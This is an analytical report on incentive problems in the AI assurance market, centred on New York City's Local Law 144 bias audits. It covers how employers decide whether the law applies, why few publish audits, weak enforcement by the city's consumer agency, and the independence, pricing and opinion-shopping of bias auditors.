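# Incentive problems in the market for AI compliance and assurance services

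## What is sold as AI assurance, and who buys it

Assurance is a statement, usually sold as a service, that a product or organisation meets stated criteria. Accountants provide it for company accounts, and inspectors provide it for fair-trade goods. Over the past few years, a similar market has developed for artificial intelligence. Companies pay outside firms to check a system for bias, certify that their staff can use AI competently, or confirm that their documents and procedures match a law or standard. The buyers are mostly companies that build or use AI, but the people who rely on the result are often others, such as job applicants, customers or regulators.

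Suppose a retailer with offices in New York and Amsterdam gets more applications than its recruiters can read. It licenses software from a vendor, the company that builds and sells the tool, to recommend which applicants to interview. Salespeople will probably soon offer the retailer a bias audit for New York, AI literacy certificates for its recruiters and, for Europe, either a conformity tool or a certificate for the way it manages AI.

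### The bias audit

The law requires AI assurance most directly in New York City. *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), which are roughly software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use an AEDT only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days beforehand. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) writes the detailed rules and has enforced them since July 2023.

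The retailer pays for a report whose core is a table of rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women advance to an interview, the selection rate is 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group rate, so it is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women and 1 for men.

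US regulators have long used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule to flag possible adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group, whatever the intent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (an impact ratio below 0.8) as evidence of adverse impact. The women in the example have an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. If 39 of them had advanced instead of 40, the ratio would be 0.78, which is below the threshold.

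New York's Local Law 144 borrowed the ratio but not the threshold. DCWP tells employers in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, although other anti-discrimination law still applies. Under Local Law 144 alone, a retailer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can keep using the tool if it publishes that ratio.

The federal rule may not last much longer, because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law, plans to rescind the guidelines that contain it. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives November 2026 as the projected date of the final rule and January 2027 as its effective date. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Employers would remain liable for adverse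 impact, because that liability comes from the Civil Rights Act, not the guidelines. New York's formula would also remain, because the city wrote it into its own rules. However, the race and sex categories in those rules come from a federal reporting form, the EEO-1, which the EEOC also proposes to abolish.

New York City requires the audit and wants job applicants to rely on it. *Auditing Work* (2024), an interview study of 16 experts and practitioners in the New York regime, explains that published results were meant to inform job-seekers, and that pressure on reputations was meant to push employers and vendors towards fairer tools. Some of the auditors interviewed doubted that a notice and an audit would let an applicant judge whether to ask for a human reviewer, or whether to apply at all. The employer's lawyers and the vendor's prospective customers probably read the audits more closely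 than applicants do.

### Literacy certificates and conformity products

The retailer buys its recruiters a training course, with a certificate in each person's name. Sellers of such courses cite the EU's 2024 AI Act, which includes a provision on the AI literacy of staff. The certificate records attendance, and perhaps a pass in a test whose difficulty the seller chose. The retailer's compliance department keeps it on file in case a regulator or client asks. An applicant in Amsterdam has a stake in whether the recruiter can spot a bad recommendation, but she will never see the certificate.

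A conformity tool is software that lists the requirements of a law and matches each one to a document or a control, often with a score. For example, *NYC Local Law 144*, a web page by the small seller KYE Protocol, rates the seller's own product "67% covered" on the New York law. The seller lists three requirements, gives itself full marks for the bias audit and half marks each for candidate notice and publication, and takes the average. This percentage corresponds to nothing in the law, and an employer that audits its tool but sends no notice has broken the law whatever its score.

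A management-system certificate covers an organisation's procedures rather than its software. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, sets out how an organisation should govern its AI through policies, risk assessments and regular reviews. A certification body inspects those procedures and issues a certificate if they meet the standard. The retailer could therefore earn one honestly while its screening tool still rejected women at twice the rate of men.

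Some of the demand for conformity products comes from the law. In the EU, the provider of a high-risk system must show that it meets legal requirements through a procedure called conformity assessment. Depending on the case, the provider does this itself or uses a notified body, a private organisation authorised by an EU state. In the example, the provider is the vendor, and the retailer mainly wants evidence that the vendor has done its part. The remaining demand is commercial. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an audit can certify that a technology meets industry standards that customers care about, even where no law requires them.

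### Who pays whom

The retailer pays the vendor for the software. It also chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement known as "audited party pays". An organisation that wants a literacy or management-system certificate likewise pays the firm that grants it.

Under Local Law 144, DCWP also lets a vendor commission an independent audit of its own tool, although the legal duty stays with the employer. In an example in New York City's rules, an employer asks the vendor for a bias audit, and the vendor gives an independent auditor the records it has collected from several employers. The rules do not cover who pays in that case, but presumably the vendor does and recovers the cost through its licence fees.

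The auditor is in a difficult position because the employer carries the duty but the vendor often holds the data. One auditor in *Auditing Work* called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party", and others said non-disclosure agreements kept them from the records they needed.

The regulator, DCWP, does not approve auditors, and employers need not send it their audits. Employers post the audits on their own websites, and there is no central register. Job applicants do not pay for the audit, choose the auditor or have any say over what the auditor examines, though they can complain to DCWP if they suspect that an employer skipped the audit or the notice. One interview participant said that candidates' needs differ so much from an enterprise's that the firm did not think it could be expected to satisfy both.

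### Testing, checking, certifying and advising

Sellers use "audit" and "assurance" for several kinds of work. In one kind, an examiner tests a system directly by choosing inputs and recording the outputs. For the retailer's tool, that might mean submitting pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name. Cen and Alur call this black-box access and argue that auditors should have it as a minimum, partly because the resulting evidence can be confidently attributed to the system.

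Checking a client's own claims is a different job, in which the examiner starts with a figure someone else produced and tests whether it is accurate. In Cen and Alur's comparison, American car makers must disclose fuel economy figures, which they verify themselves and the Environmental Protection Agency can then audit.

A New York City bias audit is often closer to a check of records than a direct test of the tool. The auditor calculates rates from data that the employer or vendor supplies, and may never operate the tool. Those rates can also reflect recruiters' decisions. In the city's example, 100 Hispanic women apply for a job and 40 are "selected for an interview after use of an AEDT" (automated employment decision tool). If recruiters looked at the tool's output and then made their own decisions, the 40% selection rate describes the software and the recruiters together.

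Certifying procedures, as under ISO/IEC 42001, is one step further from the software. Advising is another matter again, since an adviser works for the client and has no duty to pass judgement for anybody else's benefit. In the New York market the two run together. *Auditing Work* sorts its participants into four roles:

- preparing a client for an audit
- carrying out the audit and writing the report
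- suggesting ways to reduce whatever bias turns up
- certifying that an audit was done properly

Several participants filled more than one role. Some also sold ethics training, data-governance support or a software platform, and some were helping clients prepare for other laws that might be coming. Two of them said that this wider work paid better than helping with audits. Those two also refused to call themselves auditors, because they thought an auditor should not give advice. Two others noted that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law on corporate accounts, bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

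Law firms also sell advice in this market. WilmerHale's client alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement by DCWP and urges companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The advice is sensible, but it also promotes the firm's services.

"Third-party" also has more than one meaning. Cen and Alur reserve it for an examiner the audited organisation did not hire, such as a regulator, a journalist or a non-profit group. They call a hired outsider an external auditor, so by their definition every auditor the retailer or its vendor pays is external. The trade uses "third-party" more loosely, so a reader who sees the phrase "third-party audit" still needs to find out who paid for it.

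### How large the market is

The best-known figures come from the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025. It estimates that the UK AI assurance market had over 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus the cost of what they buy in, so it is smaller than their sales.

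The estimate comes from Frontier Economics, a consultancy that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology hired to produce it. According to Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, the department commissioned the work to support the market's growth and strengthen Britain's position as a leader in it. A government press release, *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*, mentions "plans to corner a new AI trust industry". These aims don't make the estimate wrong, but they give both the department and the consultancy a reason to favour a high figure.

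The breakdown suggests that they did. *What is AI assurance*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, reports that only 84 of the firms specialise in AI assurance and that these account for about £360 million of the total. The government acknowledges that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. The £1.01 billion is therefore a poor guide to what companies spend on outside auditors. Forecasts deserve even less weight. BCS cites a projection of more than £6.53 billion by 2035, while the government's roadmap projects over £18.8 billion for the same year if barriers to AI adoption come down. The second figure is nearly three times the first, and such projections mostly express ambition. Sellers still repeat the higher figure, as in ISMS.online's *Can the UK create a multibillion pound AI assurance sector*, a compliance vendor's blog post that cites "nearly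 £19bn".

### Three pressures on the result

The most obvious problem is how auditors are paid. Local Law 144 requires a new audit every year, so an auditor who reports embarrassing ratios risks losing the client the next year. Two participants in *Auditing Work* thought the financial incentive might make independence difficult.

Vague standards make it easier to act on that incentive. DCWP lets auditors use test data when an employer has too few real records, but it has set no requirements for that data and no threshold for statistical significance. Auditors could not agree on what an auditor is. Britain has a similar gap. *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists three ways the government considered of vouching for assurers: certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance processes and accrediting firms. The government chose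 to start with individual professionals and left the other two for later.

Audit results also serve as advertising. *Auditing Work* found 19 published New York audits, five of them from vendors, whom the law does not require to publish anything. Vendors most likely pay for audits they do not legally need because the audits help sell their tools, so they will want attractive numbers. One auditor explained that the city's guidance has almost nothing on how to sample the data, so an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

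## Deciding whether to commission and publish a bias audit

Most employers publish no audit, and an outsider usually can't tell whether they have broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its screening software counts as an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) and so whether the law applies. It makes this decision before looking for an auditor, and it doesn't have to show anyone its reasoning.

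### What counts as an AEDT

The definition covers machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics and AI, so the retailer's main question is whether its software falls under the words "substantially assist or replace". DCWP's rules define those words narrowly. According to a client note from the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets the test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other evidence.

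Suppose the retailer ranks applicants by a formula that gives 40% weight to the software's score, 35% to a recruiter's rating and 25% to experience. The software's score carries the most weight, so the software is an AEDT. If the retailer swaps the first two weights and never lets the score overrule anyone, the same software falls outside the law, although the ranking of applicants may hardly change. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that two employers with identical models can therefore have different legal duties. An applicant assessed by the same tool at both companies could find a published audit at only one of them.

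A recruiter who receives 2,000 applications and opens only the 200 with the highest scores has let the software reject the other 1,800, whatever weight the company's policy gives the scores. On a natural reading of the rules, the employer relied on the output alone for those 1,800 people. Its lawyers could still say that recruiters make the decisions, and no applicant could contradict them. Some employers also seem confused about when the law applies. Wright and colleagues found notices assuring applicants that the company did not rely solely on such tools, but that is not enough to exempt an employer from the law. One employer posted a bias audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not an automated employment decision tool.

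City Council member Laurie Cumbo sponsored the bill in early 2020, and it became law at the end of 2021. It applies to employers, not vendors, partly because a city has power over employers within its borders but not over software companies based elsewhere. DCWP then held two rounds of rule-making and public comment, postponed the start date twice and issued final rules in April 2023. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, which the research institute Data & Society submitted in the second round, described the law as a duty to account for how these systems treat the actual population of job seekers, but the final rules let many employers use such systems without any accounting.

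Business groups had an interest in a narrow definition, and DCWP consulted them, but it is unclear how much they influenced the wording. In Mayuga (2025), *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, the head of the agency at the time told the City Council that it had held roundtables with auditors, business advocates and civil rights advocates, and had tried to balance the needs of businesses with the rights of applicants. She also said that DCWP had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and that the outgoing administration had given it no new resources for the law. An agency without expertise or new resources has its own reasons to prefer a rule that covers fewer companies.

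Wright and colleagues would define an AEDT by what the software does, so any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking would count, however the employer claims to use it. This would close the gap that the retailer's formula relies on. It would also cover tools that recruiters mostly ignore and remove one benefit of the present wording, which gives employers a reason to rely less on software.

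### What 155 students found

The best early evidence on how employers used this freedom comes from the same study. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell students searched for audits and notices as a determined job-seeker might. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list of recent employers of Cornell graduates, leading internship providers and companies from their own pilot study, excluding businesses far from New York.

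After an hour's training, each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching the company's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked what the students recorded and removed documents that were not audits or notices. To protect the students, the researchers had them stop before applying for jobs, so they could not have seen notices that employers send only to applicants.

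Eighteen of the 391 employers had posted an audit (5%) and 13 had posted a notice (3%). Among the 267 with open jobs in New York City, the figures were 14 and 12. Only 11 employers had posted both. Employers from the pilot study were on the list because they had already published audits, so the 5% probably overstates how common publication was among similar employers. The sample also leans towards the professional jobs that Cornell graduates take, and the results might be different for warehouses or restaurants.

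Even the published audits were hard to find. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often ran out of time. Employers had put the documents in website footers, careers FAQs, drop-down menus and PDFs, among privacy policies, diversity reports and pay audits. Only 31% of the documents that students identified as bias audits actually were. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, found two audits that the students had missed by emailing the employers on the researchers' behalf.

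The 18 audits included only 13 different reports, because some employers had reposted their vendor's. Most were PDFs with tables and little explanation. Wright and colleagues judged that none contained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. None reported how human recruiters score on the same measure, which is the comparison an applicant most needs. Without it, an applicant who learns that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.85 for women doesn't know whether a person would treat her better.

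Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports fell below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. The study gives the share above the threshold as 96%, though nine out of 386 would leave nearly 98%. The reports also left out about a fifth of the ratios, mostly for indigenous groups, because DCWP lets an auditor omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. One report, by the auditor Holistic AI for the property company Lendlease, gave no impact ratios by race or ethnicity.

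### Why a missing audit proves nothing

It is tempting to conclude that 95% of these employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues refuse to, and they coined the term null compliance for the situation in which an employer posts no audit and outsiders cannot tell whether it broke the law or was never covered by it. They list seven explanations for an employer's silence:

- It doesn't use an AEDT.
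- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool is outside the law.
- It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit and is keeping it back to limit its legal risk.
- It sends the notice to applicants by email or post.
- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

An employer may have no audit summary or notice on its website for several reasons, which differ greatly in law. An employer that doesn't use an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) has done nothing wrong. One that uses a covered tool while waiting for an auditor has broken the law, as has one that has an audit but doesn't publish it. An employer that has decided the law doesn't cover it may be right or wrong, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision. An employer may lawfully send the notice by email, but this explains only a missing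 notice, because the audit summary must be posted on a website.

The 5% is therefore a rate of visible compliance, and nobody can work out the rate of violation from it without knowing how many employers use covered tools. Surveys suggest that AI is widespread in recruitment, but they don't measure use under the law's unusual definition. The researchers sent 387 emails, and 26 employers completed their survey. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one of the other three had stopped using the tools for New York jobs while keeping them elsewhere. Employers that had ignored the law had little reason to reply, so these answers are only weak evidence of how common each explanation is.

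### Whether employers hide bad results

Wright and colleagues suspect that the published ratios look good because employers with bad ones keep them private. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.5 has satisfied Local Law 144, but has also given rejected applicants' lawyers a figure they can use in a discrimination case. No federal agency has offered a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to hold an audit against the company that discloses it. A lawyer might reasonably advise the retailer that breaking the city's law is less risky than publishing the audit.

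The researchers don't claim to have proved that employers withhold unfavorable audits, but they have evidence beyond the skewed numbers. The auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work*, their companion study, thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The researchers also know of one employer that took its audit down before the students began searching. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The employer never answered the researchers' questions, and it may have removed the audit because it stopped using the tool in New York.

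A rough calculation shows how hard it is to reconcile the auditors' accounts with the published figures. If a perfectly fair tool advances half of every group, a group of 100 applicants will have an observed rate below 40% nearly 2% of the time by chance. That puts its impact ratio below 0.8 against a group at exactly 50%. About 2.3% of the published ratios fell below 0.8. Chance would produce fewer such results in larger groups, so this is only a guide to scale, but the published ratios look rather like those of unbiased tools tested on modest samples. If most tools on the market do break the rule, something is keeping the bad results from being published.

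Published audits may look favorable even if employers' lawyers aren't holding back the bad ones. Vendors know the 0.8 threshold and can tune their products to pass it. An employer that sees a poor early result might drop the tool, which is roughly what the City Council hoped for. The choice of data can also make a tool look better than it is without anyone withholding a report. I'd give the auditors' testimony the most weight because they were describing audits they had carried out, but they were a small group, and their business benefits if people think hiring software is biased.

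To confirm the suspicion that employers withhold their worse audits, a researcher or regulator would need the unpublished ones, which the auditors have. A list of every audit completed by a few large audit firms, with the lowest impact ratio in each and whether the client published it, would show whether the unpublished audits were worse. Auditors bound by confidentiality agreements won't volunteer such a list, so getting it would probably take a subpoena or an agreement to remove the clients' names.

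Because audits are renewed yearly, a cheaper test would be to check whether the employers with the lowest ratios in one year are the most likely to publish nothing the next. Researchers would still have to find out whether the employers that published nothing had stopped using the tool. Either test could show that employers withhold bad results, but not that they do so for fear of lawsuits. Embarrassment or a vendor's objections could have the same effect. The best evidence on motive would come from a change in legal risk. If employers began publishing poor ratios after a safe harbour took effect, the lawsuit explanation would look much stronger.

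### Two complaints in two years

An employer considering not publishing a bias audit will want to know whether anyone checks. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined DCWP's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes the findings in detail on the blog of DCI, a consultancy that sells such bias audits. The state's auditors interviewed city staff, read DCWP's policies and records, made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and repeated one of DCWP's own compliance reviews.

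DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Nobody has ruled on these potential violations. DCWP had a formal workbook for such investigations and access to technical staff at the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but according to DLA Piper it used neither in reaching its conclusions.

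The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. DCWP therefore inspected employers that had posted something and did no comparable review of those that had posted nothing. This makes publication look even worse for the retailer, because publishing an audit exposes its methods and dates to criticism that an employer can otherwise avoid unless somebody complains.

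Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), a local news report, reports only two complaints about automated hiring tools during the audit period. The hotline may partly explain why there were so few. Three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls never reached DCWP, and an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Most of the test calls were not logged as complaints about hiring tools. Applicants also have to suspect that software rejected them before they can complain, and an employer that skipped the audit may also have skipped the notice to applicants.

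DCWP nevertheless treated the small number of complaints as reassuring. Mayuga told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency had not received many and would continue with an "education-first approach". DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Staff would route and track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether audits are up to date, and ask employers for interviews and demonstrations.

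DCWP turned down the proposals that would have tested its view. It would not study why complaints were so rare or set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations that the state's auditors had found, though it might look at some of them.

Sources disagree somewhat about whether DCWP could do more under the current law. Wright and colleagues wrote that Local Law 144 gives it no proactive investigatory powers. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely attempts it. WilmerHale notes that DCWP's commissioner can issue subpoenas, which suggests that the agency has the means to ask an employer what software it uses.

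### Enforcement under a new commissioner

Sam Levine took over DCWP at the start of 2026, after running consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. He has more resources than his predecessor. Levine (2026) reports in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* a budget of about $78.5 million for the coming fiscal year and an authorised staff of 561, the highest in the agency's history, although only 409 posts were filled in May. DCWP also has a new research and analytics division for complex investigations.

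In his first months, DCWP secured $5 million from three delivery apps over minimum pay, $1.5 million from Dunkin' and Taco Bell franchisees over work schedules, and more than $875,000 from the delivery company HungryPanda over illegal fees. None of the cases in Levine's testimony concerned Local Law 144, and he didn't mention the law. No fine under it had come to light by early December 2026, almost three and a half years after enforcement began.

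Enforcement could increase. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine set out an AI strategy in the autumn that emphasises enforcing existing laws. Julie Won, a council member, has proposed an office of AI oversight inside DCWP with an online complaints portal. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), the office's director would also recommend enforcement action. The bill was still in committee in June. The Council has shown less interest in changing the scope of the 2021 law. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees but keeps the old definition of an AEDT.

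### What silence costs

The penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. If DCWP treats each day of use as one violation, a full year costs between $182,500 and $547,500. The retailer can set these sums against its other costs, though it has to guess most of the inputs. The figures below are assumptions for illustration:

- An audit costs $20,000.
- The chance that DCWP catches a silent employer and fines it for the whole year is 1%, at the top rate. This is generous to DCWP, given its record.
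- Publishing a bad ratio raises the chance of a discrimination suit that year by three percentage points, and a suit costs $1 million.

| What the retailer does | Audit fee | Expected fine | Expected extra legal cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits, gets good ratios, publishes | $20,000 | $0 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Audits, gets bad ratios, publishes | $20,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Audits, gets bad ratios, withholds them | $20,000 | $5,475 | $0 | $25,475 |
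| Never audits | $0 | $5,475 | $0 | $5,475 |

Never auditing is the cheapest choice by a wide margin. A retailer that has already paid for an audit and dislikes the result saves about $24,500 by hiding it. Publishing the bad result would be cheaper only if the chance of a fine exceeded about 5.5% at the top rate, or about 16% at the bottom rate. Even a retailer sure of good ratios would save money by buying a $20,000 audit only if the chance of a fine exceeded about 3.7%. At the cost of a lawyer's memo, a retailer can also lawfully avoid the audit by changing its weights so that the software no longer counts as an AEDT.

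The result depends heavily on what counts as one violation. As Wright and colleagues point out, the text of the law doesn't specify whether the unit is the system, the applicant or the job posting. If DCWP counted each applicant, and the retailer screened 100 New Yorkers a day, the maximum penalty for a year would be $54.75 million. A 1% chance of that is an expected penalty of $547,500, which would lead any sensible retailer to publish. DCWP could change employers' behaviour substantially by announcing that it would count this way and then doing so once, although a court might not agree.

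The legal-cost assumption is the weakest. Wright and colleagues argue that litigation can cost much more than the city's fines, but the case they cite doesn't illustrate this well. The tutoring company iTutorGroup, whose software automatically rejected older applicants, settled with the EEOC for $365,000 in 2023, less than a year of the city's fines at the maximum rate. Class actions can cost far more, and lawyers' fees are extra. The table also assumes that a hidden audit stays hidden. If a plaintiff obtained it in court, the retailer would have to explain why it kept using a tool it knew had a bad ratio.

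The law firm DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside counsel carry out a privileged review of their current audits, so they can fix any gaps before a regulator finds them. Legal privilege generally protects confidential legal advice from disclosure in court. Such a review may well lead to better audits, but the public won't see its findings.

### Lawsuits and the federal retreat

In 2024, Wright and colleagues were most concerned that the EEOC could treat a published ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate. That danger has shrunk. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability, which makes employers answerable for adverse impact they did not intend. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a federal memo in June 2026 went further and argued that enforcing the doctrine contradicts Title VII, the employment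 part of the Civil Rights Act. The EEOC's plan to scrap the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule is part of the same policy. Former EEOC chair Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, calls this an attack on a foundational civil rights protection. She argues that until Congress passes new laws, the older ones are among the few ways to hold anyone accountable for automated hiring.

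The federal retreat makes it a little safer for a New York employer to publish a bad ratio, but probably not safe enough. Private plaintiffs can still sue under federal law. New York State has also written disparate impact into statute, as the employment law firm Schwartz and Perry explains. Once a worker shows that a neutral practice falls disproportionately on a protected group, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and justified by business necessity, and that no less discriminatory alternative exists. The city's Human Rights Law applies as well. If the federal change cuts the retailer's extra risk of a suit from three percentage points to one, publishing a bad audit costs it $30,000 in all, against $25,475 for hiding it.

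*Mobley v. Workday* shifts risk toward vendors. Derek Mobley, who says that Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sued Workday rather than the employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed Mobley to pursue his age-discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated. Mills also describes *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, which tests whether scoring applicants triggers the disclosure duties of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law on background and credit reports.

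An employer that hides a bad result can still be sued over the tool, since Mobley needed no published audit to bring his case. A good result offers less protection than it seems to, because the New York audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age. The case matters even more to vendors, because if courts hold them liable for their customers' rejections, a bad ratio in any one employer's audit could become evidence against the vendor.

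## Choosing and paying the auditor

New York City leaves the choice of bias auditor, the fee and most of the terms to the retailer, provided the auditor is independent. An auditor can meet the city's definition of independence and still have strong reasons to please the client.

### Who counts as independent

New York City's law on automated employment decision tools defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had to decide who qualifies. DCWP's first draft of the rules required only that the auditor not be involved in using or developing the tool, according to JD Supra's *New York City Updates Proposed Rules*. An auditor who owned shares in the vendor could have met that requirement.

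The final version is stricter. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines an independent auditor as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the scope of the audit. It then excludes:

- anyone who is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool
- anyone who has an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor at any point during the audit
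- anyone who, at any point during the audit, has a direct financial interest in the employer or the vendor, or a material indirect one

Past involvement with the tool permanently disqualifies an auditor, but the other two exclusions apply only during the audit. So the retailer can hire a consultancy that advised it on pay last month and hopes to sell it training next month. The rule also doesn't regulate fees. The retailer can bargain over the price, withhold payment until it has the report, and change auditors every year without giving a reason.

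The audit fee can't count as a forbidden financial interest, or no paid auditor would qualify. A large advisory contract is harder to classify, because it gives the auditor a stake in the client's goodwill, and DCWP sets no figure at which an indirect interest becomes material. The rule also doesn't specify whether suggesting changes to a tool counts as helping to develop it, so it is unclear whether an auditor who tells a vendor how to raise a low ratio can audit the same tool the next year.

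During the consultation, a member of the public who signed as Chris suggested that the city regulate auditors too. The comment is still on DCWP's page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. DCWP did not adopt a licensing scheme.

### How auditors read the rule

For *Auditing Work*, Lara Groves and four colleagues invited 42 people to talk about the New York regime and interviewed 16 of them between July and December 2023. They recruited through published audits, their own contacts and other interviewees. Some auditors with published audits declined, and the big management consultancies are absent because they weren't doing this work. Some of the researchers had also taken part in the consultation on the rules, on the civil-society side. The interviews are good evidence of what auditors disagree about but weaker evidence of how common any practice is.

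The four roles the study identified overlapped considerably. Six participants carried out audits and wrote the reports, five also advised on reducing bias, and at least three prepared clients beforehand. Two certified that an audit had been done properly, and both also carried out audits. With no recognised standard for the work, participants based their authority on backgrounds in social statistics, software engineering, human resources or occupational psychology. One followed ISAE 3000, a general international standard for assurance work, and draft criteria written by another organisation in the study.

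Some employers had kept the audit in-house, reasoning that a different department counted as independent. This looks like a plain breach of the rule, since that department's staff still work for the employer. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), slides for a meeting shortly before enforcement began, states that a business using or developing a tool can't audit it. During the consultation, one hiring platform had asked for internal teams to replace independent auditors, but DCWP kept the independence requirement.

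Many participants were auditing companies they already worked for. They disagreed about whether that mattered, especially when the other work was advice. One participant, from a law firm, saw no conflict between advising a client and auditing it independently. Another, who was one of the two who refused the title of auditor and earned more from wider advice, held that "nothing that an auditor does should be taken as advice". If the people with the strictest view of independence move into advice because it pays more, people with a looser view will be left to do the auditing.

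### Who sells audits, and for how much

The market is small. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) found 11 auditors behind the 44 reports it collected, which employers and vendors had published by early November 2024. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20% of the reports and BABL AI produced 16%, so these three firms account for about 25 of the 44. The number of unpublished audits each firm has done is unknown, and including them could change the shares considerably.

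Auditors in this market usually sell other things too. Holistic AI's web page *NYC Local Law 144* advertises a governance platform that handles audits, documents and continuing compliance. BABL AI's *NYC Bias Audit* offers employers and vendors compliance tools and a free downloadable package. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm, Eticas.ai, built to streamline employers' compliance with the New York law. DCWP's rule permits auditors to offer these products as long as they had no part in the hiring tool itself.

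Prices are hard to find, and the available ones come from sellers. In *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?*, Langley (2026) says that most firms publish no price, that independent auditors usually start at $1,500 to $2,000, and that large firms' complex jobs commonly reach the low-to-mid five figures. Langley writes for Bias Audit USA, which charges $1,950 for one tool and $3,950 for two or three. Another seller, SOMA, lists an audit with posting at $9,000 on its *LL 144* page and promises it in 21 days.

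A retailer confident of good ratios would save money by buying a $1,950 audit, because the expected fine for never auditing is $5,475. If the auditor's time is worth $150 an hour, that price covers 13 hours of work, which is enough to calculate ratios from a spreadsheet and write them up but not to find out where the spreadsheet came from.

Clients seldom change auditors. Gerchick and colleagues found 13 reports with results for both 2023 and 2024, and in almost all of them the same auditor did both years' audits. Clients might keep an auditor because they are satisfied with its work or because it is agreeable. These figures wouldn't include an employer that got a bad report, dropped its auditor and published nothing.

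### How an audit can tilt without fraud

The simplest way for a company to get a favorable audit is to shop around. Suppose the retailer's tool has a true impact ratio of 0.78 for women, just under the four-fifths threshold. Honest auditors won't all arrive at 0.78, because they must choose which dates to cover and how to treat duplicate applications and withdrawn candidates. Cen and Alur point out that DCWP's rules leave it largely to the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

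If the auditors' figures scatter around 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.04, any one auditor has about a 31% chance of reporting 0.8 or more. If the retailer gets trial figures from three auditors and hires the one with the highest, the chance rises to about 67%. This assumes the three figures are independent. Auditors working from the same data would differ less, so the real effect would be smaller. None of this involves lying, and the winning auditor may sincerely believe that its method is the best. Over time, though, the firms whose methods happen to give clients higher figures will get more of the work.

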